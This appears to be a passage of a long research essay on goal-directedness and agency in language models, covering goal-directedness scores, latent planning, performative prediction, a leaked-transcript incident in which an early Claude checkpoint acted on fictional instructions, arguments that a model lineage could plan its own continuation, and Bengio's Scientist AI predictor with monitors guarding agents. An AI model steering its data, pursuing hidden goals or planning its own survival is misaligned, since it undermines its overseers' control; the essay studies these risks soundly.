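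Kenton and colleagues raise their objection about the rock in the pipe against this test. A language model could get undeserved credit in the same way by reciting the winning moves of a famous chess game. It would look as if it were trying to win until its opponent made a different move. They also note that the test is less informative when few behaviours are possible. If a mouse makes a single choice between left and right, "it goes right" is already as short as any description of its goal.

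### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores how goal-directed a system is instead of classifying it as an agent or a device. The score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness, is how much better we can predict the system's choices by assuming that it pursues a goal, with some level of competence, than by guessing at random.

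Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. Random guessing gives each choice a log-probability of ln 0.5 = −0.69. The best prediction based on the goal is that the mouse will go towards the cheese with probability 0.8, which gives an average of

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would get 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

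A system's score is always zero for things it cannot affect. A model learning from fixed text therefore scores zero for any goal about what the text says. With tools, the same model could get a positive score for a goal about the height of a tower. Success at an easier task also earns a lower score. In a small grid world, the best policy scored 37.8 when one square counted as the goal but only 18.9 when four did, because more policies would then do well by accident.

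MacDermott and colleagues warn against scoring a language model on the text it writes. Any model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt would get the maximum score, since we could say its goal was to write exactly those words. We have to score it on something outside the model, such as the tower.

They also criticise Kenton and colleagues' causal test because its result depends on how a researcher draws the diagram. The test counts the mouse as an agent if the diagram has separate variables for mechanisms, but not if it shows the same facts without them. Their own score avoids this problem, but it reflects behaviour only under the conditions tested. If the coin is always at the end of the level, the score cannot be used to identify which of the two CoinRun policies pursues the coin.

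Everitt and colleagues wanted to separate a model's pursuit of a goal from its ability to achieve it. They define goal-directedness as

(actual result − random result) / (best result the model's abilities allow − random result)

For example, if random choices produce towers averaging 15 cm, the model's abilities would allow 18 cm, and it builds towers of 17 cm, then its score is 2/3. To estimate what a model's abilities would allow, the researchers tested each skill separately. They asked the model to estimate the height of a single block, recorded its errors, and simulated the towers it would build if it always measured as carefully as it did in that test.

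The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times with each number of blocks. The tasks included building two towers of nearly equal height. In one version, they replaced a fifth of the model's actions with random ones and sometimes inserted irrelevant Wikipedia passages into the program's replies.

Most models did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer readings of each block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take several readings, and went ahead without them. Three of its readings were above 10 cm, although no block was that tall.

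The models ranked similarly across the tasks, which suggests that the score measures something fairly stable. The score was also distinct from ability. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building specified towers, but did no better than the other models when it also had to decide what to build. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but its results still fell well short of what its abilities allowed.

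A model with a low score may still have goals, because Everitt and colleagues measured only how well the models pursued the goal in the prompt. They note that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short. A model that stops measuring early could therefore be pursuing brevity. All eight models are also old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and concludes that nobody can objectively measure goal-directedness from a model's behaviour or internal states. That may be true of a single number meant to apply everywhere, but it is still informative that the same model measures a block more carefully in one task than in another.

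Behaviour is also limited as evidence of a system's goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a system with the wrong goals may behave helpfully because doing so serves those goals. Researchers would have to look inside the system to find out whether this is happening.

### Planning inside the model

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) looked for plans that a language model forms without writing them down. They count a representation as a plan only if it causes both a later word and the words that prepare for it, so finding a future word in the model's internal state is not enough. For example, a model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "The capital of Texas", but it would write "is" next with or without that representation.

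Researchers gave five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights, sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". A model has to anticipate "accountant" to continue with "an". The largest model chose "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that called for it, while the two smallest always chose "a".

The researchers then identified internal features that represented the planned word. When they switched these features off, the models became less likely to write "an" where it was correct. When they made the features five times as strong in cases where a model had failed, "an" became much more likely. Neither change had much effect when the correct word was "a", which the models tended to write anyway. The effects were much weaker when the researchers held the models' other features fixed, so the "accountant" feature seems to work partly through other features that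 affect whether the model writes "a" or "an".

Longer plans were less common. Hanna and Ameisen describe 2025 research in which Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". A feature for "rabbit" was active before the model wrote the second line, and changing the feature changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. The larger Qwen models found a rhyme for more than half of 985 opening lines, but they rarely planned the rhyme far in advance.

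This evidence comes mostly from models that had more than next-word training. Claude 3.5 Haiku is a finished chat model, and the main Qwen experiments used versions further trained to follow instructions, though Hanna and Ameisen also tested base models, which have had only the initial training on text. The main results therefore can't show that training on fixed data is enough to produce planning. But there is a good reason to expect it to produce short plans, because whenever the training text contains "an accountant", a model that anticipates "accountant" will have a lower loss on "an".

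Choosing "an" because "accountant" is coming still falls far short of Turner's standard for an agentic policy, which involves planning towards a goal. A model with tools can do much of its planning in writing. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it needed to find the blocks' heights before building, and that sentence became part of the input for its next step.

### What each stage of training supplies

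Most deployed language models go through pretraining, the initial training on fixed text, and later reinforcement learning. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that pretraining already teaches a model to infer the beliefs and goals of a text's likely author. These inferences then influence what the model writes, much as a person's intentions influence what they say. A pretrained model could therefore imitate either a careful or a careless engineer measuring blocks, and the prompt might not make clear which to imitate.

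*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* suggests that later training narrows this range by making some characters harder for the model to simulate, and that it also teaches the model to treat its outputs as actions with consequences. The essay's example is that recent models are much less willing than older ones to explain how to build lethal weapons. *From Simulation to Enaction* found that instruction-trained models show extra confidence when reading their own answers, which fits this account.

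The loop doesn't require either kind of training, because a program can run the outputs of any model. But GPT-4 and the eight block-stacking models had all been through both kinds, so the experiments with them don't show how much of their goal-directed behaviour came from each stage. A better experiment would test the same model on the block tasks before and after its reinforcement learning.

### The identity objection

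Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, argue that we have to be able to identify something as the same thing over time before we can call it an agent. They think that systems built on language models struggle to meet this condition for four reasons:

- The model keeps no record of one call when it receives the next.
- The same prompt can produce different answers.
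- A small change in wording can cause a large change in behaviour.
- The model knows its surroundings only through text, which may be ambiguous or leave things out.

Perrier and Bennett do not think memory or tools solve these problems. A stored memory is just more text in the prompt, and the model may contradict it. Two agents can share one model, and one agent can switch between several memories. Tools leave a useful record of what the system did, but a cleverly worded prompt can still lead the model to misuse them. Perrier and Bennett suspect that developers cannot remove the instability without losing some of the versatility that makes language models useful.

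One reply is that people are inconsistent too. Perrier and Bennett answer that a person continues to exist however we describe them, while a language-model agent depends on its description. But if we altered the notebook that somebody with severe amnesia relies on, they might go to the wrong house or take the wrong medicine, and we would still call them an agent. The objection is more convincing about whether a system can keep a promise for a year than about whether it is pursuing a goal in a single run.

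In the block task, the transcript provides most of the continuity. If Claude replaced Gemini after the third measurement, it could read the same instructions and measurements and finish the tower. The pursuit of the goal would continue even though every weight had changed, which is a reason to look for the agent in the whole deployed system rather than in the frozen model.

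## A predictor retrained on data it has influenced

A deployed system can keep affecting the world after it finishes a task. If a language model explains compound interest to a student and the student posts the explanation on a forum, the next model may learn from the post. That model still trains on fixed data, but developers assemble a new training set for each generation, and earlier models influence what goes into it.

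### A forecast that changes what it predicts

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Suppose a newspaper publishes a forecast every Friday of the probability that the local petrol stations will run dry over the weekend. When the forecast is high, drivers rush to fill up. If the paper publishes the forecast f, the probability of a shortage is

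p = 0.3 + 0.5f

The paper starts with a forecast of 0. After a year, its records show shortages on 30 per cent of weekends, so it retrains its forecasting model on those records and publishes 0.3. The probability of a shortage is now 0.45, so the next retraining gives 0.45, and the one after gives 0.525. Each retraining halves the remaining distance to 0.6, where the forecast matches the probability and stops changing.

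The paper measures its error as (y − f)², where y is 1 if there is a shortage and 0 if there isn't. The expected error is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which for this example simplifies to 0.3 − 0.1f.

| Published forecast | Probability of a shortage | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Retraining stops at 0.6, but the paper would have a lower error if it always announced that a shortage was certain, because the panic this caused would make shortages more predictable. The forecast would still be wrong one weekend in five.

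Perdomo and colleagues have a name for each of these forecasts. They write D(θ) for the data that result from deploying a model with weights θ. A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower loss on the data it produces:

θ_PS = argmin over θ of E[loss(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ_PS)

A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when every model is judged on the data that it would itself produce:

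θ_PO = argmin over θ of E[loss(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

The forecast of 0.6 is stable, and the forecast of 1 is optimal. If forecasts had no influence, D would be the same for every model, and both definitions would reduce to ordinary supervised learning.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if the loss is well behaved and the model's influence is weak enough. For the newspaper, raising the forecast by 0.1 must change the probability of a shortage by less than 0.1. Otherwise, retraining may never settle. Suppose all drivers avoid a bridge when an app puts the chance of a jam at 0.5 or more, and all take it when the forecast is lower. A forecast of 1 leaves the bridge empty, so retraining gives a forecast of 0. Drivers then jam the bridge, and the next retraining gives 1 again.

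Weak influence also brings the stable and optimal forecasts closer together. If the 0.5 in the petrol example were 0.05, the two forecasts would be 0.316 and 0.306, and the paper would gain almost nothing by misleading its readers. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that stable models can be far from optimal when influence is stronger, and develops algorithms that look for the optimal model directly.

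### Adapting and steering

The newspaper adapts to its data when it retrains, because it takes last year's weekends as given and finds the forecast that fits them best. It would be steering its data if it chose a forecast partly for the effect on next year's weekends. The difference shows up in the slope of the expected error:

slope = 2(f − p) + 0.5(1 − 2f)

The first term is how the error would change if the forecast moved but the probability of a shortage stayed the same. The second accounts for the forecast's effect on that probability. At 0.6, the first term is zero and the second is −0.1, so a higher forecast would reduce the error. Retraining uses only the first term, so it stops at 0.6.

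Treutlein and Hudson's *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* describes training that leaves out the second term as having a "stop-gradient". It suggests that a model trained on historical data could learn exactly how its predictions affect the world without learning to use this influence, since using it gains nothing on data that the model cannot change. If there are several stable forecasts, the starting point determines which one retraining reaches, and it may not be the one with the lowest error.

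A predictor can have a large effect on events without steering them. Retraining raised the probability of a petrol shortage from 0.3 to 0.6, although no step of the calculation took the forecast's effects into account.

The retrained newspaper also seems to pass the causal test for agency, because its forecasts would change if they affected drivers differently. If high forecasts led drivers to leave their cars at home, so that p = 0.3 − 0.5f, retraining would settle at 0.2 instead of 0.6, but only because the records had changed. If drivers instead stopped reading the paper after the forecast had settled at 0.6, and a refinery strike kept shortages at 60 per cent, the records would look the same as before. Retraining would then leave the forecast at 0.6, even though it no longer affected anything. By contrast, a newspaper that had been publishing 1 to steer its readers would respond to losing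 its influence by dropping to 0.6, because exaggerating would no longer reduce its error.

### Which learning algorithms steer

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether learning algorithms would steer their own data when their designers did not want them to. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's data that the algorithm causes. For example, a news site can predict clicks better by learning what its readers like, or by driving away the readers who are hard to predict. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive to change the data in this second way "hidden" if the algorithm would not learn to act on it even with unlimited training, and "revealed" if it would.

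In the first test, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the intended answer is 0 for each. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero on the next step. A learner can therefore make its next prediction easier by making a larger error now.

Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never did this. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners in large populations often steered, and more frequent copying made steering more common. Each learner's gradient was still computed only from its current error, but a learner that happened to predict above 0.5 got easier numbers to predict, scored better and was more likely to be copied.

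The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its past self. Cooperating loses the learner half a point in the current round but gains it a whole point in the next. The learner is meant to maximize only its score in the current round, so it should always defect. A simple policy-gradient method did so, but it often cooperated once population-based training was added.

Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, failed this test even with no population of learners to select from. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. The learner usually repeated its last action, so most of its cooperation came just after cooperation, when rewards were higher, and most of its defection came just after defection. Its value estimates for the two actions therefore ended up about equal. So a learner can end up choosing actions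 that raise later rewards even if its designers set it to ignore those rewards and never select among learners.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose users became more interested in the topics it showed them and left if it bored them. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate. Among recommenders that were more than 60 per cent accurate, it also made users' interests change faster and further, but at lower accuracy it caused less change. They built the shifts into the simulation, so the results don't show how easily real readers change. The results do show that two learners with the same measure of success can affect their users differently because of how they learn.

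One remedy was to rotate the learners among several copies of the environment, so that the benefit of steering went to whichever learner arrived next. This nearly eliminated steering in most versions of the two tests but did not work well in the recommender simulation.

### How a model's outputs return to training

For language models, Kulveit and colleagues foresaw three routes from a model's outputs to later training, each with a tighter feedback loop than the one before:

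1. People publish the outputs on the web, and developers collect them for the next model.
2. Developers use conversations with a model to fine-tune its later versions.
3. The model learns continuously, with its outputs and users' responses updating its weights.

The first route now carries a lot of text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examined 5.1 million web pages from 2019 to 2026, correcting for errors in AI-detection software. It estimates that 24 per cent of the pages available to web crawlers in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. That share had risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 in the two years before. It was 27.5 per cent on the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses, and 11.6 per cent on the most connected ones. Developers filter what they collect,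 so the share in training data could be quite different.

Anthropic describes one case in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. The company had published experiments in which researchers told an earlier model, as part of a fictional scenario, that its training involved a chicken company called Jones Foods. About 150,000 transcripts from these experiments ended up in Claude Opus 4's pretraining data without the instructions that set up the fiction. An early checkpoint then sometimes behaved as if it had received those instructions. In one test that used the transcripts' distinctive format, a user asked the checkpoint how it was, and its reasoning included a reminder to put Jones Foods' interests first.

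Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the transcripts affected the model's behaviour more broadly. The company largely removed the problem by training the model to respond to the experiment's prompts as Claude Sonnet 3.7 had, and began adding codes to its published transcripts so that developers can exclude them from training. The incident shows that one model's outputs can change its successor's behaviour through the loosest of the three routes. The change did not benefit the earlier model or lower the later model's loss on any other text.

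Researchers are also building systems for the tighter routes. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) observes that a model normally learns nothing from being used, and proposes collecting records of its ordinary work and training on them separately. *CLaaS* (2026) trains on an agent's work during deployment and loads the new weights into the running service.

### What could select for steering

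*Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* argues that retraining could favour computations that make the world more like a model's own predictions. Suppose a model produces a very good explanation of a mathematical formula, and users repeat it in blogs and papers. When the next model trains on these, gradient descent will strengthen whatever computation produces the same explanation. The essay calls this part of its argument speculative and says the process does not require the model to want anything.

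This mechanism is plausible, but it favours text that people copy. A chain letter spreads in the same way, without having any goal. Steering towards a lower loss is different, because the lower loss doesn't reinforce the behaviour that caused it. Suppose a model persuades schools to teach a rigid essay format. Students' essays become more predictable, so the next model has a lower loss on them. Its loss would be just as low if it were disposed to give schools the opposite advice. Gradient descent therefore wouldn't strengthen the habit of giving the original advice unless that advice appeared in the training text.

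Competing models trained on the same essays also benefit. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) describes thousands of models drawing on shared collections of text and adding their outputs to those collections. This resembles the rotation that discouraged steering in Krueger and colleagues' tests, because a model that makes text predictable mostly helps other models.

Selection can also come from people who choose which outputs to keep. The Midjourney image generator, for example, shows users four pictures for each request, and one public dataset includes only those that users chose to enlarge. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, studied what happens when each new model learns only from the chosen outputs of the last. They prove that the outputs move towards whatever people like best, although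 each model is trained only to imitate its data, without being given a score.

Suppose a model gives a clear explanation 10 per cent of the time and a muddled one otherwise. Users see two explanations and keep one, and when the two differ they choose the clear one three times out of four. If a is the current share of clear explanations, the next model's share is

a² + 2a(1 − a) × 0.75

Over five generations, the share rises from 10 per cent to 14.5, 20.7, 28.9, 39.2 and then 51.1 per cent. Each model learned from fixed data, and the users did all the selecting, although the rise makes it look as if the models were trying to explain things clearly. If the users had preferred flattery, the models would have become more flattering.

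Users' tastes may also change with what they read. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let preferences drift towards the model's outputs. When the model learned only from outputs that users had chosen, any output with a big enough early lead could take over completely, after which users preferred it too. With enough outside data in every round, the model and its users reached the same end point wherever they started. This influence between model and users is close to the mutual pull between a model and the world that *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* describes, and human-written text limits it. The final state can depend entirely on an accident at the start, which is not what one would expect if something were choosing that state.

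Developers also select among models when they decide which ones to build on. If a company kept whichever model best predicted text that the model had influenced, it would recreate the conditions in which population-based training produced steering. But developers care more about test scores and sales. They also release only a few models a year, whereas Krueger and colleagues' recommender experiments compared 20 learners every ten steps. So this selection pressure is probably weak for now, and it favours selling well more than making text predictable.

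The pressure could be much stronger if a model learned continuously by reinforcement. Treutlein and Hudson point out that policy gradients and Q-learning score each prediction by what follows it, so they include the prediction's own effect, which training on past data leaves out. Developers have a reason to use such methods. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared several ways of keeping models up to date and found that online reinforcement learning absorbed changed facts most effectively, though noisy rewards could mislead it. Kulveit and colleagues expect a tighter feedback loop to make models more like agents. On this evidence, it matters at least as much whether the updates score an output by its consequences, because a model could learn every night from the day's conversations and still only adapt to them.

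A model may steer even if its training didn't select for steering. Treutlein and Hudson acknowledge that a model rewarded only for accurate predictions may still pursue some other objective in unfamiliar situations. For instance, it could have learned to plan by predicting text about people who plan.

### Can a lineage plan?

Leventov claims that a lineage of language models, with the internet as its memory, can plan its own future, even without its developers knowing. In this account, a new model learns about its predecessors, identifies with them and forms beliefs about what its lineage will be doing in a future year such as 2030. To be consistent, it must also have beliefs about the years in between, and Leventov regards this series of beliefs as a plan. When users ask about the future of AI, the model answers in line with the plan. Its answers influence what people do, and some of the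 answers end up in the next model's training data. Leventov argues that this process could be dangerous even with only one new model a year, because governments and societies often take a year to react to anything.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) found some evidence for one link in this chain. In *Alignment Pretraining*, they trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on different amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Extra documents about badly behaved AI made the models behave worse, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut their rate of misaligned behaviour from 45 to 9 per cent. Later training weakened these effects but didn't remove them. So if a model's writing about AI is used to train its successors, it could help to make them behave like the AI it describes.

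But a prediction that comes true because people believe it is not yet a plan. Suppose the web is full of articles saying that a company will soon discontinue its language models. The next model learns to predict this and tells users so. Customers move to a competitor, and the company closes the project. Every step of Leventov's mechanism has worked, and the lineage has ended as a result. A lineage that planned to survive would have compared this outcome with what would happen if it told users something else. In terms of the petrol example, Leventov has described how a lineage could arrive at 0.6, but planning would require something that could find 1.

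It is also unclear which lineage would be planning. Kulveit and colleagues say that successive models must be similar enough to identify with one another, but each model also learns from text by its competitors. The early version of Claude Opus 4 did, in a sense, take on its predecessor's circumstances by treating the Jones Foods instructions as its own. But Anthropic's staff noticed this, decided it was undesirable, and used an older model's answers to correct it. Without the developers, the lineage is a series of models that each fit the text they receive, some of which their predecessors wrote.

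## A proposal for a predictor that is not an agent

The newspaper could have lowered its error by announcing petrol shortages that its readers would then cause, but retraining never led it to do so. A more capable predictor might learn to, particularly if trained on the results of its own forecasts. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to build a predictor that models how its forecasts affect the world but doesn't choose them for those effects. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls this design Scientist AI. In June 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal organisation with $40 million in philanthropic funding, to develop it. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, researchers were still building the system in November 2026.

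### What makes a system agentic

Bengio and colleagues think that agency depends on three properties, each a matter of degree. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but cannot move, has none, however intelligent they are. Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another when all else is equal. They claim that people could lose control of a system only if it has all three. Scientist AI is meant to have as much intelligence as possible, very few affordances and no goals.

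A chess program has a goal in this sense because it prefers its own victory to its opponent's, although the rules favour neither. A program that learns to label photographs with an ordinary prediction loss has no such preference unless its designers count mistakes about dogs twice as heavily as mistakes about cats. A language model trained only to match human text also has no goal, on this view, until later training rewards it for pleasing people. The result was different under the causal test because a low loss counted as the goal of the training process, whereas Bengio and colleagues ask about preferences over what happens in the world.

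### Theories and answers

Scientist AI has two parts. A world model proposes theories about what causes what, and weighs each by how well it explains the data and how short it is. Every extra bit in a theory's description halves its starting probability. An inference machine then takes a question X and a possible answer Y, and averages over the theories T:

P(Y | X) = Σ P(T | data) × P(Y | X, T)

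Suppose two theories explain a patient's fever equally well. Under one, a certain drug would do harm in 20 per cent of cases, and under the other it never would. The machine should put the chance of harm at 10 per cent. An ordinary network might learn only the second theory and predict that the drug is safe.

Nobody can sum over every possible theory, so neural networks approximate the sum. One network is trained to generate each theory with a probability proportional to the theory's weight. If two theories have weights of 3 and 1, the network should produce the first 75 per cent of the time and the second 25 per cent, whereas a network that maximised its score would always produce the first. Exactly one set of probabilities minimises the loss, so a perfectly trained network could not favour an answer because of that answer's effects.

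Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, add a rule that software must sort every record in the data into observed facts and things that somebody said. "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward" is recorded as a claim that the Flat Earth Society made in 2025. To explain why the society wrote it, the system has to consider the claim's truth as one possible cause and estimate how likely it is to be true. Given a plea for survival, Scientist AI should learn that somebody made it and work out why, whereas an ordinary language model learns to continue the plea. The 2026 paper gives requirements for the sorting software but no finished method. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues would also train the predictor from scratch, since an existing language model has already learned to imitate people.

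### Keeping effects out of the forecast

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested asking the predictor about an imaginary world in which somebody deletes its answer before anyone reads it. A forecast about that world cannot make itself true, but it may be wrong about the real world, where people do read the answer.

The 2026 design faces the effects directly. It treats publishing a forecast as an intervention, much as Ortega and colleagues treated the model's own pulls on the slot machines. The network estimates what would happen if the system published a forecast q. A separate program, the scaffold, then looks for a forecast that would still be right once it was public:

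q = Q(y | x, do(publish q))

where Q is the network's estimate that y is true, given x. In the petrol example, only 0.6 qualifies. If several forecasts qualify, the scaffold chooses between them by written rules that people can inspect. Somebody still has to choose, but the choice is in readable code instead of the network's weights.

Accuracy alone would not prevent steering, as an example in the 2026 paper shows. A counter moves one step left or right at a time along a numbered line. The system publishes a probability that the next move will be to the right, and any value it publishes from 0.25 to 0.75 becomes the true probability. A predictor could therefore take the counter to +10 while making only correct forecasts, by publishing 0.75 whenever the counter was to the left of +10 and 0.25 whenever it was to the right.

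Bengio and colleagues rule this out with a symmetry condition. If nothing known about the past distinguishes left from right, a predictor with no preferences should treat mirror-image situations alike. A predictor that publishes 0.75 at +5 must then publish 0.25 at −5, which pushes the counter away from +10. But the condition would still allow a predictor to steer the counter to 0, because pushing inwards from both sides is symmetrical. The protection depends on how many symmetries of this kind the world has. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat and leave it for later work.

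The proposal applies the condition to the training process, because a half-trained network makes lopsided errors anyway. It also forbids rewarding a predictor for the effects of its published answers, whether through the loss, the updates or the choice of which checkpoint to keep.

### The 2026 safety bound

The formal result assumes that the system checks each answer before releasing it. Suppose the predictor puts the chance of some specified harm at 1 per cent if the system stays silent and 5 per cent if it answers. The odds of harm rise from 1 in 99 to 1 in 19, and their logarithm rises by ln(99/19) ≈ 1.65. If the designers had set the limit at 1, the system would give no answer. A predictor counts as dangerous if its answers would still raise the odds of harm too far despite this check. The theorem is

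P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when randomly initialised predictors are grouped by their loss. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the risk is at most one in a million. If C is instead a billion, the bound is 1, which doesn't limit the risk.

The proposal therefore depends on R and C both being small, and the paper gives arguments for this but no measurements. R should be small because a serious harm would require many wrong verdicts of "safe" that fit together. If it took 20, each with an independent one-in-ten chance, the chance of all 20 would be 1 in 10²⁰. C should be small because training uses no signal about consequences, so it doesn't directly favour the dangerous predictors.

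LawZero describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The result covers hidden goals in the predictor, but not deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agentic systems built around the predictor. The paper also leaves out interacting predictors and attackers who choose the training data. It acknowledges that the symmetry condition is difficult to check from a system's behaviour.

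### How much depends on fixed data

A predictor trained on fixed data cannot lower its training loss by arranging to receive easier data, as some of Krueger and colleagues' learners did. But ordinary language models are also first trained on fixed data, and Bengio and colleagues regard these models as a likely source of unintended goals because they imitate people who have goals. So fixed data can't be the main reason the proposed predictor would not be an agent.

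Training on fixed data does not by itself keep feedback out. If LawZero released several predictors trained on the same data and kept the one whose forecasts came true most often, it could select for steering, as population-based training did. To prevent this, the proposal bans choosing checkpoints by their results in the world.

Scientist AI would also produce much of its own training material. The inference machine can learn from examples that the world model generates, and the network that generates theories learns from scores on its own output. This is close to on-policy data. But unlike in most reinforcement learning on language models, the scores are calculated from a fixed dataset and a fixed preference for short theories, so the network's output cannot raise its score by changing the world.

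Cutting off feedback from the world isn't enough either. A chess program that learns by playing itself gets no such feedback, yet it still learns to choose moves that make it more likely to win. The objective also has to reward matching the right probabilities, with no outcome that counts as winning. Bengio and colleagues also rely on the system having no memory between questions, which makes it harder for the system to pursue anything over time.

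Restricting the predictor's output to probabilities is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because the answers to a million questions can together convey a great deal of information, and a long series of answers about the next step can amount to a plan. Bengio and colleagues treat the restriction as one layer of protection among several.

The theorem also applies only to a single training run. Developers may add the observed effects of published forecasts to the next predictor's dataset, so a series of Scientist AIs could still adapt to its own influence, as the retrained newspaper did.

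### Asking a predictor what an agent would do

A predictor doesn't have to be an agent to write what an agent would write. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) point out in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that a very strong game of chess was probably played by exceptional humans in 1990, but almost certainly by a computer in 2022. As AI improves, asking a predictor for outstanding work increasingly means asking it to predict what an AI would produce. When they gave a version of GPT-3.5 the title "The future of AI", it wrote an article and, at the end, attributed it to "an AI writer".

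The danger grows as the requested document becomes less likely to exist. Suppose someone asks for a document from next year that completely solves AI safety. If there is a 0.1 per cent chance that people will write one, and a 0.5 per cent chance that a hostile AI will publish something that looks like one, the hostile AI is five times as likely to be the author. A good predictor would mostly imitate the hostile AI. The predictor could do damage this way without being superhuman, as could a person trying hard to give the advice a hostile AI would give.

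Hubinger and colleagues would ask the predictor for work by humans in circumstances where there is no powerful AI. This is safer, but it limits the results to what some conceivable human could produce. Under the Scientist AI proposal, users would ask whether a proposed solution works instead of what a document would say. The predictor would then treat the document as evidence about its author, who may be lying.

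That helps people who ask factual questions. But Bengio and colleagues argue that a good Scientist AI would retain enough information to reproduce ordinary next-word predictions. They intend this to reassure readers that the design loses no ability. A user could then recover the simulated agent by asking for its words one at a time, unless the check on harmful answers stopped them.

### Tools that people turn into agents

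People have argued for years about whether a tool AI, which only answers questions, would stay a tool. *Tools want to become agents* imagines asking one for the best plan to achieve some goal. Because the AI is one of its owner's most effective resources, the best plan may well be to let it act. An owner who followed that plan would turn the tool into an agent, even if the tool had no desire to be free.

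In an exchange headed *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"*, someone imagines an AI that searches for the report that would most effectively cure a patient's disease. The report it finds eliminates the disease by frightening the patient to death. The reply is that a tool would separate finding the answer from deciding how to present it, so it would never search for words by their effect on the reader. Scientist AI makes a similar separation between the network and the scaffold.

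Despite this separation, users can still add a loop of their own. Bengio and colleagues describe a program that asks Scientist AI what an agent would do to achieve a goal, carries out the answer, and includes the result in the next question. The same arrangement let frozen language models stack blocks. As a safeguard, Bengio and colleagues propose having another copy of Scientist AI block dangerous questions and answers, and they say that laws and security are also necessary.

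They also want to use the predictor as a guard alongside agents. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agentic program proposes installing a software patch. The predictor forecasts the likely consequences, and the wider system adds independent checks and operational controls. LawZero is now researching agentic extensions of its own. Such a system could be an agent even if its predictor were not, and the 2026 theorem would not show that the whole system was safe.

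### Whether agents would do better

The writer Gwern makes an economic objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Gwern argues that AIs that act for themselves and learn how to learn will be more intelligent, efficient and valuable than AIs that only inform people, because every problem is fundamentally a reinforcement-learning problem. The passive Atari networks support part of this argument, since they did badly on data that were good enough for the active ones. Language models are some evidence against it, since they acquired most of their knowledge from fixed text.

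Bengio and colleagues reply that a predictor can help choose data without pursuing a goal. If two theories are equally likely, an experiment that would turn out the same under both provides no information, while one that would turn out differently under each provides one bit. Bengio and colleagues would train a generator to propose an experiment more often the more information it is expected to provide, and people would decide which experiments to run.

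This is a good answer about science, but it makes the system somewhat more like an agent. Active inference also favours actions that reduce uncertainty. Over several rounds, the system's proposals would influence the data it learned from, and Bengio and colleagues accept that they would have to guard against proposals to tamper with the source of its information.

The objection matters most for the plan to use Scientist AI as a guard. According to the proposal, a guard must be at least as capable as the agent it checks. If Gwern is right that agents will be more capable, the guard will fall behind just when people need it. Companies also have reasons to build agents whether or not a safer predictor exists. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, notes that the companies' users want agents.

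### An agent inside the predictor

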